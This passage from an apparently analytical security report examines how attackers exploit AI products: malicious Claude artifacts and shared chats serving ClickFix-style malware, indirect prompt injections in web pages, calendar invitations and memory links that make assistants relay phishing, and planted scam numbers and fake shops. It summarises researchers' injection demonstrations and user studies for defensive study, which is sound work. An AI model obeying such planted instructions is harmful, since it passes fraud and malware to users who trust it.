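Huntress is also unclear about how the chats reached the top of the results. It says they appeared above the organic (unpaid) results, which suggests they were advertisements, but also that they surfaced organically through search engine manipulation. This affects the attacker's costs, because an advertiser pays for each click, unlike someone who manipulates the rankings.

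It is uncertain whether the ClickFix label fits these attacks. Huntress wrote in December that the incident was not ClickFix, because it lacked the usual fake security check, but by the following summer it was calling the same chats "ClickFix-like". They are ClickFix by the definition used here, since the victim runs a copied command to fix a supposed problem. But if analysts disagree about such cases, any count of ClickFix attacks will depend on who counts them.

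Attackers have kept using this method. In August 2026 the security company Cato Networks reported a variant built around a fake download of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Sponsored Google results led Mac users to the fake download, which again installed AMOS.

### Claude artifacts and shared chats

By February 2026 attackers were also using Claude. One malicious artifact drew at least 15,600 views, the largest known audience for any of these lures. The view count doesn't measure infections, and some viewers will have been researchers or people who left immediately.

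From April to June 2026, attackers in another campaign went through 106 hostnames in six waves, or more than one a day if they spread them over the full three months, and moved to Claude shared chats along the way. One plausible reason for the move is that browsers and security companies kept blocking the old addresses, in which case a trusted address would raise the pass rate. Another is that more visitors complied on Claude's site, which would raise the compliance rate. Saving money on web addresses is an unlikely reason, because 106 new domains would cost only around $100 at about a dollar each, and many hostnames are free subdomains of a domain the attacker already has.

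Malicious pages are harder to block on a shared site. A security company can put a criminal's domain on a blocklist without inconveniencing anyone else. If it blocked Claude's domain, it would cut off every customer who uses Claude, so it has to find and block each malicious page separately.

Huntress investigated one victim of a malicious shared Claude chat, who had searched Google for Claude on a Mac and clicked a sponsored result. The result opened a chat that posed as an installation guide from Apple Support. The chat's command led to MacSync, an infostealer that took passwords, cookies, Telegram sessions and the keys to cloud accounts. The lure was a little implausible, since Apple has no reason to publish support guides as Claude chats, but the victim was looking for Claude and had arrived at Claude's site.

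### Custom chatbots

*Hackers Use ChatGPT Custom GPTs in ClickFix Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes a September 2026 campaign in which attackers disguised custom GPTs as legitimate products and got people to run commands in PowerShell, a command tool in Windows. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that any user can set up with a name and instructions of their choice. One in the campaign was named "Plus 5.6", which sounds like a subscription tier with a version number.

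A custom chatbot could be more persuasive than a shared chat because it can respond to doubts. A visitor who hesitates can ask whether the command is safe, and the chatbot answers under instructions the attacker wrote. However, the model may recognise the command as malicious and warn the visitor. The attacker can reduce this risk by keeping the dangerous part out of the conversation, as with the fake security check that Keverenge described.

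### FakeAgent

The best-documented campaign is the one Huntress named FakeAgent. In July 2026, people who searched Bing for Claude's desktop app saw an ad that linked to a public artifact on Claude's real site. The attackers had made the artifact look like the official download page. Its download button sent visitors to a domain the attackers controlled, which served a doctored installer.

FakeAgent's victims downloaded and opened a file instead of running a command, so the campaign was not ClickFix. The attackers therefore had to get the file past the checks that ClickFix avoids. Securonix's *FakeAgent* describes several layers of disguise, including a test for whether the program was running on a researcher's simulated computer. The final payload was SectopRAT, which steals files, passwords and card details and gives the attacker remote control of the machine. SectopRAT looked up its instructions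 in transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, which defenders cannot take down as they would a web server.

TechRadar's *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain* reports that at least 29 organisations were infected, all on 21 and 22 July. Huntress reported the artifact to Anthropic, which had removed it by the time Huntress published its findings on 22 July. According to Huntress, Anthropic shows the standard disclaimer on public artifacts but does not vet them in advance.

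The artifact had 7,100 page views before Anthropic removed it. With 29 organisations infected, that is about one for every 245 views, or 0.4%. This is the closest available estimate of a hosted lure's success rate, and it could be too high or too low.

Several things make it too low:

- Huntress sees only its own customers. Victims who use another security company, or none, are missing, as are people at home.
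- It counts organisations. If three employees of one firm installed the fake app, they count once.
- Some views did not come from potential victims. Researchers, Anthropic's staff and automated scanners also open such pages, and one person may load a page several times.

The true rate could have been lower than 0.4%, because some of the 29 may never have seen the artifact. Huntress kept finding infections through the attackers' download domain into August, weeks after the artifact had gone, so victims could reach that domain through other advertisements. If some of the 29 had already done so on 21 and 22 July, they should not count towards the rate. The organisations that Huntress describes as "hit" might also include some where security software stopped the malware before it stole anything.

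These uncertainties allow estimates of the lure's success rate that differ by a factor of more than 100. If Huntress sees one victim organisation in 20, and half the views came from researchers, scanners and repeat visits, then 580 organisations fell for the lure out of 3,550 real visitors, a rate of 16%. If Huntress saw every victim, all 7,100 views were real visitors, and 20 of the 29 organisations came through other advertisements, then the rate was 0.13%. Both sets of assumptions are invented, but nothing published rules out either of them.

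The 0.4% is even less reliable when applied to other campaigns. It would turn the 15,600 views of the February artifact into 64 infected organisations, but no evidence supports that number. The two lures had different visitors, and the share of them who were Huntress customers is unknown.

### Search engines supply the visitors

Almost all of these lures depend on search, because people are unlikely to come across one shared chat among millions on an AI company's site by chance. The December chats appeared in Google's results, sponsored Google results led to the Claude installation guide and the fake Codex download, and FakeAgent's visitors came from Bing.

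Ordinary malware campaigns get their visitors the same way. Microsoft's *ACR Stealer* (2026) describes a ClickFix campaign that didn't use an AI company's site. Its victims probably came through malicious advertisements or manipulated search results.

Through search, attackers reach people who already want to do something. Someone who gets an unexpected email about disk space has no reason to act on it, whereas someone who has just searched for how to free up disk space expects instructions and will probably follow them. People who search for an app likewise expect to install one. A high compliance rate among such visitors may therefore have little to do with the site where they find the lure.

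Advertisements cost attackers much more per contact than email does. Suppose each click costs $1, against one cent for each email in the earlier example. If the attacker makes $136 per victim, 1 in 136 clicks (0.74%) must produce a victim to break even, before any fixed costs. At the 0.4% rate from FakeAgent, the attacker would pay $245 in advertising per infected organisation and lose money. The attacker would pay only $12 per victim at the 8.3% rate from Storm's postcard page.

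FakeAgent could still have been very profitable at 0.4%, because access to a company can be worth far more than $136. Microsoft's 2025 report describes how one group spreads the infostealer, access brokers sell what it collects, and ransomware groups buy it to break into companies. An attacker who advertises from a hijacked account also pays nothing for the clicks.

A trusted address may also help an attacker's advertisement pass the search engine's review. A reviewer has less reason to suspect an ad that leads to Claude's real site than one that leads to a newly registered domain. Search users also see a familiar address before they click. No one has published how many such ads Google or Bing reject, so any increase in the pass rate is as hard to measure as any increase in compliance.

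### How long the lures last

Huntress reports that hosted lures are short-lived, which fits FakeAgent. Anthropic removed that campaign's artifact no later than the day after the first known infections. Ordinary lures can survive longer. Hudson Rock expects an ErrTraffic lure to stay on a hacked website for weeks or months, because the site keeps working normally for its owner and most visitors, but it has no data behind this estimate. Google Safe Browsing is also slow to flag phishing sites, which helps ordinary lures survive.

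A lure may stay online for less time if an attacker moves it from a small hacked website to an AI company's site. The AI company can delete the page itself, has a reputation to protect and receives reports from researchers, while the owner of the hacked website may not know that anything is wrong.

Losing a lure page quickly hurts these attackers less than it hurt Storm's spammers, who lost any visitors who arrived after a site had closed. An attacker who advertises can publish another artifact or shared chat in minutes and point the same advertisement at it. It does more harm to the attacker if the search company closes the advertising account or if defenders block the server that delivers the malware. FakeAgent's artifact was gone by 22 July, but its download domain was still infecting people in August.

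The effect of removing one page therefore depends on timing. If the FakeAgent artifact collected its 7,100 views evenly over two days, it gained about 150 views an hour. Removing it 12 hours sooner would have prevented about 1,800 views, which corresponds to about seven of the 29 organisations at the observed ratio. The attackers might have regained some of those views with their next page.

### What a fair comparison would need

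No publicly reported campaign ran the same lure both on and off a trusted domain, which is the comparison needed to measure how much the address affects the lure's success.

Two campaigns on fake sites are fairly close comparisons for FakeAgent because they used much the same bait. Hackread's *Fake Anthropic Sites Deliver Fileless Infostealer to Claude Code Users* describes manipulated search results that led people looking for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to an imitation Anthropic page with a ClickFix command. Sophos' *Donuts and Beagles* analyses a fake Claude site that installed a backdoor. The site was on a lookalike domain, and the attackers probably promoted it through advertisements. Attackers can evidently find victims without the real domain. But the two campaigns' payloads differ from FakeAgent's, and success rates can't be compared because there are no matching figures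 for visitors and infections.

Even with infection counts for every wave, it would be hard to tell whether the campaign that moved from one hostname to another and then to Claude shared chats did better because of the move. Attackers tend to change their wording, advertisements and malware as they go, and any of those changes could explain a better result.

Counting the reported cases does not help much either, because hosted lures are probably overrepresented in what security companies publish. An attack that involves ChatGPT or Claude attracts more readers than another fake browser update, so companies have more reason to write about it. Microsoft found the infostealer Lumma on about 268,000 Windows devices in the 20 worst-affected countries in two months of 2025. Lumma spread by many routes, including pirated software and ordinary ClickFix pages. By comparison, 29 organisations is a small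 number, even if the real total was many times higher.

Attackers have used hosted lures repeatedly, which is some evidence that the lures work. They used them on ChatGPT and Grok in December, on Claude from February and on custom GPTs in September, and would presumably have stopped if the results had been poor. But a shared chat is free to make, so an attacker risks little by trying one, and different groups may have been trying the idea for the first time.

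Researchers could measure the effect of the address directly by buying search advertisements and sending each visitor at random to one of two identical, harmless pages, one on an AI company's site and one on an unknown domain. They would then count how many people try to follow the instructions on each page. If the true rates were 0.4% on the unknown domain and 0.8% on the trusted one, they would need about 5,800 visitors to each page for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 11,700, is fewer than visited the February artifact.

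## How can an assistant be made to repeat an attacker's message?

A hosted lure works only on people who visit the attacker's page. A relayed message can reach someone who just asks an assistant a question and never opens anything the attacker wrote. It takes four steps:

1. The attacker puts text where an assistant will read it, such as a web page, an email, a calendar invitation or a customer review.
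2. The user asks an innocent question, for example what meetings they have today or what a long article says.
3. The assistant collects material to answer the question, including the attacker's text, and the model processes all of it together.
4. The model writes an answer that contains the attacker's link, phone number, warning or advice.

The attacker's text may contain hidden instructions for the assistant (an indirect prompt injection), or only a false statement that the assistant repeats as fact. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant how to contact the payroll service. One of the pages it reads might contain a hidden instruction to add a warning about her account, or it might just list a scammer's phone number as the service's helpline. Either way, Ruth sees a tidy answer from an assistant she uses every day.

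Researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks with hidden orders. The losses that victims have reported seem to come mostly from plain false statements.

### Demonstrations by researchers

In August 2025, researchers at CloudSEK, a company that sells threat intelligence, got an AI summary to deliver ClickFix instructions. They built a web page whose visible text was about nerves and muscles. The page also contained hidden instructions for AI systems to ignore the rest and output steps for running a command, with those steps repeated many times to crowd out the visible text. Sider.ai, a commercial summarising tool, presented the steps as its summary. The researchers used a harmless command.

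CloudSEK says the attack worked in most tests but doesn't give the number of attempts, so its success rate can't be compared with those in other studies. The company repeated the test on a browser extension it had built, and concluded that any summariser that reads raw web pages without cleaning them is vulnerable. One commercial product and one home-made tool are too few to support that conclusion. CloudSEK reports no fix, and it didn't test whether users would follow the instructions shown on the screen.

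Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. An attacker who knows only the target's email address can send an invitation with instructions in its title. The instructions have no effect until the user asks Gemini about upcoming meetings and it reads the title along with the rest of the calendar. The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks on their own accounts. Some were relayed messages, in which Gemini showed the user phishing or false information. Others were cases of a deceived agent, in which Gemini opened the windows of a user's home or started a video stream.

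The study rated 73% of the threats it analysed as high to critical risks. The researchers scored each attack's likelihood from 0 to 3 on six factors, including the equipment, expertise and preparation time it needs, and took the average. For example, an attack scores 2.67, or "very likely", if anyone with a laptop could prepare it in a day and launch it at any time, it requires the target's email address, and it starts when the user asks a routine question. If that attack could cost the user a few hundred dollars, it counts as a high risk in the study's matrix. "Likelihood" here means how easy an attack is to carry out, not how often it works or how often criminals try it, so the 73% is not a success rate.

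Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google called them theoretical but added confirmation steps for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected instructions. The researchers estimate that such defences could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

*ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso in May 2026, shows a similar attack on ChatGPT. The researchers added hidden instructions to a GitHub page, opened it in Firefox and used the option to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT summarised the page correctly, then added a fake alert about a new device on the user's account, with a link to an address the researchers had chosen. A page on their own website gave the same result.

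In another version, the alert contained a QR code. A user who scans it continues on a phone, where the computer's blocklists and password manager can't protect them. ChatGPT's interface also loaded the attacker's images automatically, which let the attacker see when the target had read the summary and from which IP address.

Two separate weaknesses made this possible. The model followed instructions from the page, and developers may never be able to rule that out. The interface also turned the attacker's text into clickable links and images without showing where they came from, which ordinary software can prevent.

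Permiso first reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April, and OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce it. A more detailed revision of the report was marked as a duplicate of an earlier one, which suggests that OpenAI already knew about the problem. Permiso's timeline ends with publication on 29 May and lists no fix. In March, according to The Hacker News (2026), Permiso had also shown that a specially written email could influence Microsoft Copilot's summary of it.

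### Companies that plant instructions in assistants' memory

The best count of real-world attempts concerns advertising. In February 2026 Microsoft described companies that hide instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants save facts about their users between conversations, such as a preferred writing style, and the company's instruction may end up among them. The assistant could then favour that company when the user asks for a recommendation weeks later, by which time the user has probably forgotten the button.

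These links can get around a common defence. Developers try to make assistants treat a user's instructions differently from outside text, but these links deliver the attacker's text as the user's own request. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes how ChatGPT's website submitted such a request as soon as the user clicked the link, without asking for confirmation.

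Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. Most of the examples Microsoft prints are instructions to remember a site as an authority on some subject. The most aggressive prompts put whole paragraphs of marketing copy into the assistant's memory.

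All 31 were real businesses, and Microsoft found no criminals among them, partly because it counted only attempts to influence an assistant's memory "for promotional purposes". A link that made an assistant show a fake bank alert once would not have qualified, so the study can't show whether criminals use such links too.

The study also doesn't show how well the technique works, because Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether anyone bought anything as a result. Microsoft says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours previously reported in Copilot no longer occurred when it tested them. The count probably misses many attempts, because Microsoft looked at links in emails and most such buttons are on websites.

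The study is more informative about cost. A free software package called CiteMET supplies the code for the buttons, and a website owner can also install a plugin. CiteMET's promoters call it an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". SEO, or search engine optimisation, is the practice of getting a site to rank higher in search results. A company may try a free technique even if it thinks the chance of success is tiny, so adoption by 31 companies is only weak evidence that this one works.

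A company benefits if assistants mention it slightly more often, but a fraudster needs someone to take a specific harmful step. The memory technique could still suit a patient fraudster, who could get a fake cryptocurrency exchange saved as a trusted source and wait for the user to ask where to trade. Waiting takes no money or effort, though the user might find the entry in the assistant's settings and delete it. Microsoft also suggests that an assistant told to trust a website might trust comments that strangers post there, but it hasn't shown this happening.

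### Wrong login addresses

Sometimes an assistant gives a dangerous answer although nobody has planted anything. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, which Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025) dates to July 2025, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Netcraft, which sells protection against phishing, asked where to log in to 50 well-known brands, in the words of someone who had lost a bookmark. The answers contained 131 different hostnames on 97 domains:

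- 64 domains (66%) belonged to the right brand.
- 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked or had no active content.
- 5 (5%) belonged to unrelated businesses.

Netcraft's figures are shares of the different domains the models gave, and don't measure how often the models gave each one. They therefore don't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. Suppose 100 people ask for the same bank's login page, and the model gives 95 of them the correct address and the other five a different wrong address each. Five of the six domains it gave (83%) are wrong, but only 5% of users got a wrong one.

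An attacker could ask a model the same questions, note which addresses it invents and register the ones that are free. Some of the 28 domains would be unavailable because parked domains already have owners. The attacker also needs the model to give the same wrong address to many people, and Netcraft doesn't report how often that happens. The models did worse on smaller banks and credit unions than on global brands, perhaps because the smaller institutions appear less often in training data. OpenAI has since replaced the GPT-4.1 models several times, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest.

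Netcraft also describes a case in which the site was already malicious. When someone asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login page, its top link was a fake Wells Fargo page on Google Sites, a free website builder. In *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested seven publicly available AI search engines, using addresses from databases of known threats. The engines frequently included malicious links in their answers, even to harmless questions. The risk was higher when the question was a web address than when it was in ordinary language.

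### Scams that reached victims

In August 2025, the Washington Post reported that a traveller had searched Google for the customer service number of Royal Caribbean, a cruise line. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, showed a number that belonged to scammers. According to BABL AI's *Google AI Search Surfaces Scam Number, Dupes Traveler in Cruise Booking Fraud*, the person who answered knew details about shuttle services and fees. The traveller handed over card details, agreed to pay $768 and later discovered bogus charges.

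Scammers can get an assistant to repeat their message by posting it online, without hacking the assistant or giving it orders. Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Pointed Him to a Customer Service Number* explains that they write on review sites and message boards that their number belongs to a company, and Google may treat the claim as true if enough pages repeat it. ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025) describes a campaign from that summer in which attackers put documents with matching text on government and university websites and on forums such as Goodreads.

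In December 2025 the security company Aurascape described more such campaigns, which also used YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. One assistant gave the same fraudulent US number as Emirates' official hotline and as a "commonly used" reservations line for British Airways. Graphika, which investigates online manipulation, found scam numbers in AI Overviews for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App. The scammers were targeting people who wanted to report a fraud. These people are often upset, in a hurry and ready to discuss their accounts with a stranger.

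Scammers planted fake numbers for ordinary search engines long before AI Overviews existed. The same pages now feed both search results and assistants, so these scammers may spend almost nothing extra to reach assistants. This overlap also makes the assistants' effect hard to measure, because some victims would have found the same number in ordinary search results.

Fake shops reach people in much the same way. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley stopped operating as an independent company in January 2026, and fraudsters set up copies of its website to target customers still looking for it. By June the copies were appearing in ChatGPT's shopping results. Android Authority reports that people who ordered from fake shops of this kind lost money and exposed their card details. Talk Android's *Fake Retail Sites Slip Into ChatGPT Shopping Results* reports that OpenAI removed some of the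 sites after hearing about them.

A November 2026 study by the company Podqi measured how often this happens. Podqi asked chatbots about 151 brands: where to buy them, whether they shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that Podqi collected 6,795 answers. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky shop, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it.

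ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its risky answers. If Podqi asked all three chatbots the same number of questions, the other two warned in about 3% of theirs. These percentages don't measure how many shoppers lose money. Podqi counted shops that sell counterfeit goods as risky, as well as those that impersonate a retailer. It may also have asked about regional websites more often than real shoppers do, and those questions were more likely to bring up risky shops.

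The largest reported loss is about $2.1 million. A cryptocurrency user asked ChatGPT where to exchange one token for another, followed a link in the answer, connected a wallet and approved a transaction that gave the site unlimited access to a token. Thieves emptied the wallet within seconds. InternetUA's *Користувач втратив $2,1 млн після фішингового посилання з відповіді ChatGPT* (2026) relays this account from the victim and a blockchain investigator known as VAL. CNews' *Русскоязычный пользователь потерял $2 миллиона, перейдя по ссылке в ChatGPT* (2026) dates the theft to 12 June, and the story became public only in September. VAL then tested ChatGPT in several languages and did not get the link, but three months after the theft, this result neither confirms nor refutes the victim's story.

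VAL puts the total takings of this scheme at just over $2.2 million, so one victim supplied nearly all of it. The average loss per victim would therefore be a poor estimate of how much the next victim would lose.

Programmers have also been victims, though the assistant's role is less certain. Netcraft found a fake software interface for Solana, a cryptocurrency network, that sent users' payments to the attacker's wallet. The attacker promoted it through tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub projects, apparently so that AI coding assistants would suggest it. At least five developers copied the code into their own public projects. Only some of those projects show signs of AI coding tools, so the other developers may have found the code themselves.

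### What the attacker has to pay for

The attacker has to get the text in place, get an assistant to use it, and keep it working until enough people have asked. The difficulty of each step depends on the method.

| Method | What the attacker prepares | What the user has to do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email or calendar invitation | A message to each target | Ask about their mail or meetings | A spam filter, or a fix by the assistant's maker |
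| Hidden orders on a web page | A page that people want summarised | Ask for a summary | Removal of the page, or a fix |
| Memory link | A button or link | Click once, then ask for advice later | A fix, or the user deleting the saved entry |
| False phone number or fake shop | Matching text on many sites, or a copied shop | Ask for the number or shop | Removal of the pages, or a block on the number or shop |
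| Invented login address | A domain that the model tends to name | Ask where to log in | A new model, or seizure of the domain |

An attacker can plant a message with very little effort. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examined AI systems that search the web and write a report with sources. On many common subjects, these systems keep returning to the same Reddit and Wikipedia pages, which almost anyone can add to. Adding as few as 13 words to one such page can be enough to get the attacker's message into a report. The systems retrieved the attacker's text in 57 to 76% of runs on a given topic and cited it in 38 to 51% of their reports.

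One edit can therefore affect the answers to many different questions from many different people, while an attacker who uses invitations must send one to every target. But the attacker's text may not stay up for long on a well-run page. 404 Media reports that Reddit moderators and Wikipedia editors have noticed a flood of promotional posts meant to influence AI answers. They can delete whatever they recognise, but automatic checks may not help them much. Zhang and colleagues found that simple tools for spotting unusual text did not reliably identify the planted passages.

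An attacker who relies on summaries of a particular page has a harder time getting the message read, because somebody has to visit that page and then ask an assistant about it. If the attacker has to advertise to attract visitors, they pay for every click, just as with a hosted lure, and many visitors will read the page themselves.

How long planted text keeps working can matter more than what it costs to place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scammer spends $1,000 planting a false helpline number. Each day 500 people ask an assistant for the helpline's number, and 40% of the answers give the false one, so it reaches 200 people a day. If someone removes it after one day, each person reached costs the scammer $5. If it lasts 30 days, the cost per person falls to about 17 cents.

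An attacker can't control when a company changes its model or the software around it, and one update can end an attack for every user at once. Updates are especially likely to stop hidden instructions, since developers train models and build filters to resist them. A false phone number may last longer, because even a model that ignores every hidden instruction still has to take phone numbers from some source.

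Newer models may also be better at checking what they read. In tests that ConsumerAffairs reported in September 2026, researchers put an invented company among five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended it in 94 to 100% of runs. Only Claude Fable 5, the newest, consistently left it out. Its stated reason was that it could not verify the company. One model does not establish a trend, and its maker's training methods may matter more than its age. To fool such a model, an attacker would have to plant enough supporting pages to make the claim look verified. The phone scammers already do this, but it takes more work than adding 13 words to a Reddit page.

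## Do people believe a compromised assistant more than a stranger?

When an assistant repeats an attacker's lie, the attacker gains only if the user acts on it. People might comply more readily with a request from their own assistant than with an email from a stranger, but no published experiment appears to have compared the two using the same fraudulent request. Researchers have instead tested whether people notice that an agent's output is wrong, whether they follow a chatbot's bad advice, and how much they reveal to a chatbot that asks personal questions.

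### Manipulated agents in a simulated workplace

In February 2026 Li and colleagues published the results of HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a simulated workplace where people do ordinary jobs with the help of an AI agent. The 303 participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Most were experienced AI users, 89% had a degree, and about half used AI every day. Each did three of nine tasks without knowing the study was about security.

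The researchers had manipulated the agent in every task. For example:

- In a hiring task, hidden text in one candidate's CV led the agent to rank that candidate too highly.
- In a medical task, hidden text in a depression questionnaire led the agent to report a dangerously high score for a patient who was not severely depressed.
- In a travel task, the agent added $10 to one company's fare so that its competitor looked cheaper.
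- In a programming task, the agent recommended a malicious software package with a plausible name.
- In an email task, an attacker's message led the agent to send out personal information and then delete the evidence.

Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, but counted participants as having identified the attack only if they could also describe how it worked.

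Each participant saw one of three warnings. Some saw a static disclaimer at the start, and others saw a small reminder beside each of the agent's answers. When the agent produced something suspicious, the rest saw an alert that they had to acknowledge before continuing.

| Warning | Noticed something | IT and technical professionals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disclaimer | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
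| Reminder beside each answer | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

With the static disclaimer, participants identified the attack 2.7% of the time. The interrupting alert raised this to 17.2%, but participants who got it still noticed nothing unusual three times out of four. Every group got some kind of warning, but the static disclaimer group comes close to having had none, because only 24% of its members said they had seen the disclaimer.

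### What the 8.6% counts

Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it appears to be a share of tasks. Their methods section gives group sizes of 101, 103 and 99, while their results table gives 183, 60 and 60. No whole number of people out of 101 or 183 rounds to 8.6%. However, 183 people doing three tasks each makes 549 tasks, and 47 out of 549 is 8.6%. All the other percentages in the table above also fit this reading.

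The share of people who noticed at least one attack is therefore higher. It was 28% (85 of 303 participants) across all three warnings, according to another table in the study. In the static group, the 47 tasks could belong to between 16 and 47 people, so between 9% and 26% of that group noticed at least one attack. The rate per task is still more relevant for an attacker who tries each victim only once.

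The group sizes also cast doubt on the study's claim that random assignment produced balanced groups. A fair three-way draw would almost never put 183 people in one group and 60 in each of the others. Perhaps the researchers tested the static disclaimer first and recruited more people for the other warnings later. If so, differences between the people in each group could explain some of the gap between 8.6% and 25.0%, which is too large to be chance.

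Two other features of the design could have raised the rates. Every task contained an attack, so there is no baseline for how often participants would have answered "unsure" about an agent working properly. The sample questionnaire also reveals the manipulation two questions after asking whether the participant noticed anything. If participants filled it in after each task, they were forewarned for the second and third, and people without that warning would probably notice even less.

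### Noticing is different from complying

Someone can miss an attack and come to no harm, or suspect one and go ahead anyway. Li and colleagues do not report how often participants took a harmful step, and some tasks gave them no such step to take. In the email task, the agent leaked the information itself. In a task about cover letters, the attack only made the agent write "Universität" instead of "University". The programming task is closer to a case where the agent relays a message, because the user still has to install the package.

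The low rates also depend on how well the researchers hid the attacks. A traveller who sees two fares cannot tell that one is $10 too high without checking with the company. Most people would miss the same false fare on an ordinary price comparison website without AI. HAT-Lab shows that people often miss manipulated output, but it can't show that trust in the agent is the reason, because it had no group that faced ordinary phishing. Its rates also can't be compared with click rates for phishing emails, since many people who don't click have ignored the email.

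The results for individual tasks suggest that people notice more when the agent's work is easy to check. With the interrupting alert, participants noticed something in 40% of the cover letter tasks and 50% of the web search tasks, where they could check the work quickly. In the travel and email tasks, the rate was 15%. But with 60 people spread evenly over the tasks, each task had only about 20, so 15% is three people.

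### Experts, and warnings that reassure

IT and technical professionals noticed less than everyone else under all three warnings. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that professionals focus on the quality of the agent's work and trust the process that produced it.

The evidence that expertise made people more vulnerable is weak, and it is safer to conclude only that expertise gave no visible protection. Across all three warnings, professionals noticed something in about 44 of 357 tasks (12.3%) and everyone else in about 84 of 552 (15.2%), a gap that chance could easily produce. The two groups also did different tasks, because the programming and medical ones went to people with relevant backgrounds. In the task with the malicious package, no professional noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of the others, which may be just three people out of 37. The result for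 education is stronger. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, while those with less education noticed 10.7%.

Confidence didn't help participants notice attacks either. Those who were confident they could spot problems in AI output noticed 8.0% of attacks, and the rest noticed 8.9%. People who had heard of or experienced AI errors, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed 9.5%, compared with 5.0% for people who had not.

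Participants who missed the attack often said afterwards that they trusted AI more than before, especially if they had seen the reminders or alerts. An IT professional said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". This person seems to have taken it as a sign that the system was well protected, without asking what had triggered it. But trust may also have risen because participants had finished three tasks without apparent trouble, and the study had no group without warnings to separate the two effects.

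### Following a chatbot's bad advice

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, measured both what people did and what they noticed. They told 15 participants that a new employer had sent them a laptop and a security chatbot to help set it up. The participants then configured passwords, antivirus software, a firewall, disk encryption and a screen lock on a simulated Windows computer. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three tasks, but for the last two the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or turning off the screen lock.

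Participants followed the bad advice in 16 of 30 tasks, though the exact count is uncertain because the paper also says that eight people followed all of it and four followed some, which would make 20. Their prior knowledge made a big difference. Most refused to disable the screen lock because they understood why an unlocked computer is a risk. Many accepted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, which sounds like extra protection but causes problems.

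Some people followed advice they distrusted. One participant had little confidence in the firewall instructions but used them anyway, having never configured a firewall. Another disliked AI, opened the firewall as instructed, and later wrote that a chatbot should not be trusted with this job. An attacker therefore may not need the user's trust when the user has to finish a task and knows no other way to do it.

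However, the experiment made compliance easy. Participants had instructions to ask the chatbot and act on its advice, had no internet access to check it, and were not using their own computers. No group got the same bad advice from a printed manual or a colleague for comparison. With fifteen participants, the experiment can show that people follow such advice, but the true rate could be far from 16 in 30.

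### Chatbots that ask for personal information

The attacker may want information instead of an action. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of 12 chatbots. Each chatbot paired one of three AI models with one of four sets of instructions. One set was harmless. The other three told the chatbot to collect personal details by asking directly, by giving a useful answer before each question, or by showing sympathy and sharing stories of its own.

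All three malicious versions collected more details than the harmless one. The version that asked directly and the one that answered first collected the most, but participants found them intrusive and often lied to them. The researchers could confirm false details from 40 of the people who admitted lying, and 33 of them had talked to one of these two versions. The sympathetic chatbot collected fewer details, but participants trusted it about as much as the harmless one and rarely lied to it.

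Zhan and colleagues also compared chatbots with a web form. They invited 50 other people to enter personal details in the form in return for a more personal chat, and 12 (24%) did. In conversation with the two most successful chatbots, 93% and 97.5% of people disclosed something. But the form had a button for continuing without giving any data, while a chatbot could keep asking, and mentioning a hobby in passing counted as a disclosure. The comparison shows that a long conversation draws out more than a single optional form, and the same might be true of a conversation with a human stranger.

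*Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that each tried to get one kind of information, such as financial or medical details. The 84 participants, mostly young people with technical backgrounds, used a website that imitated ChatGPT. The chatbots used tactics from ordinary social engineering, such as deliberately guessing that the user had a large budget so that the user would correct them with the real figure.

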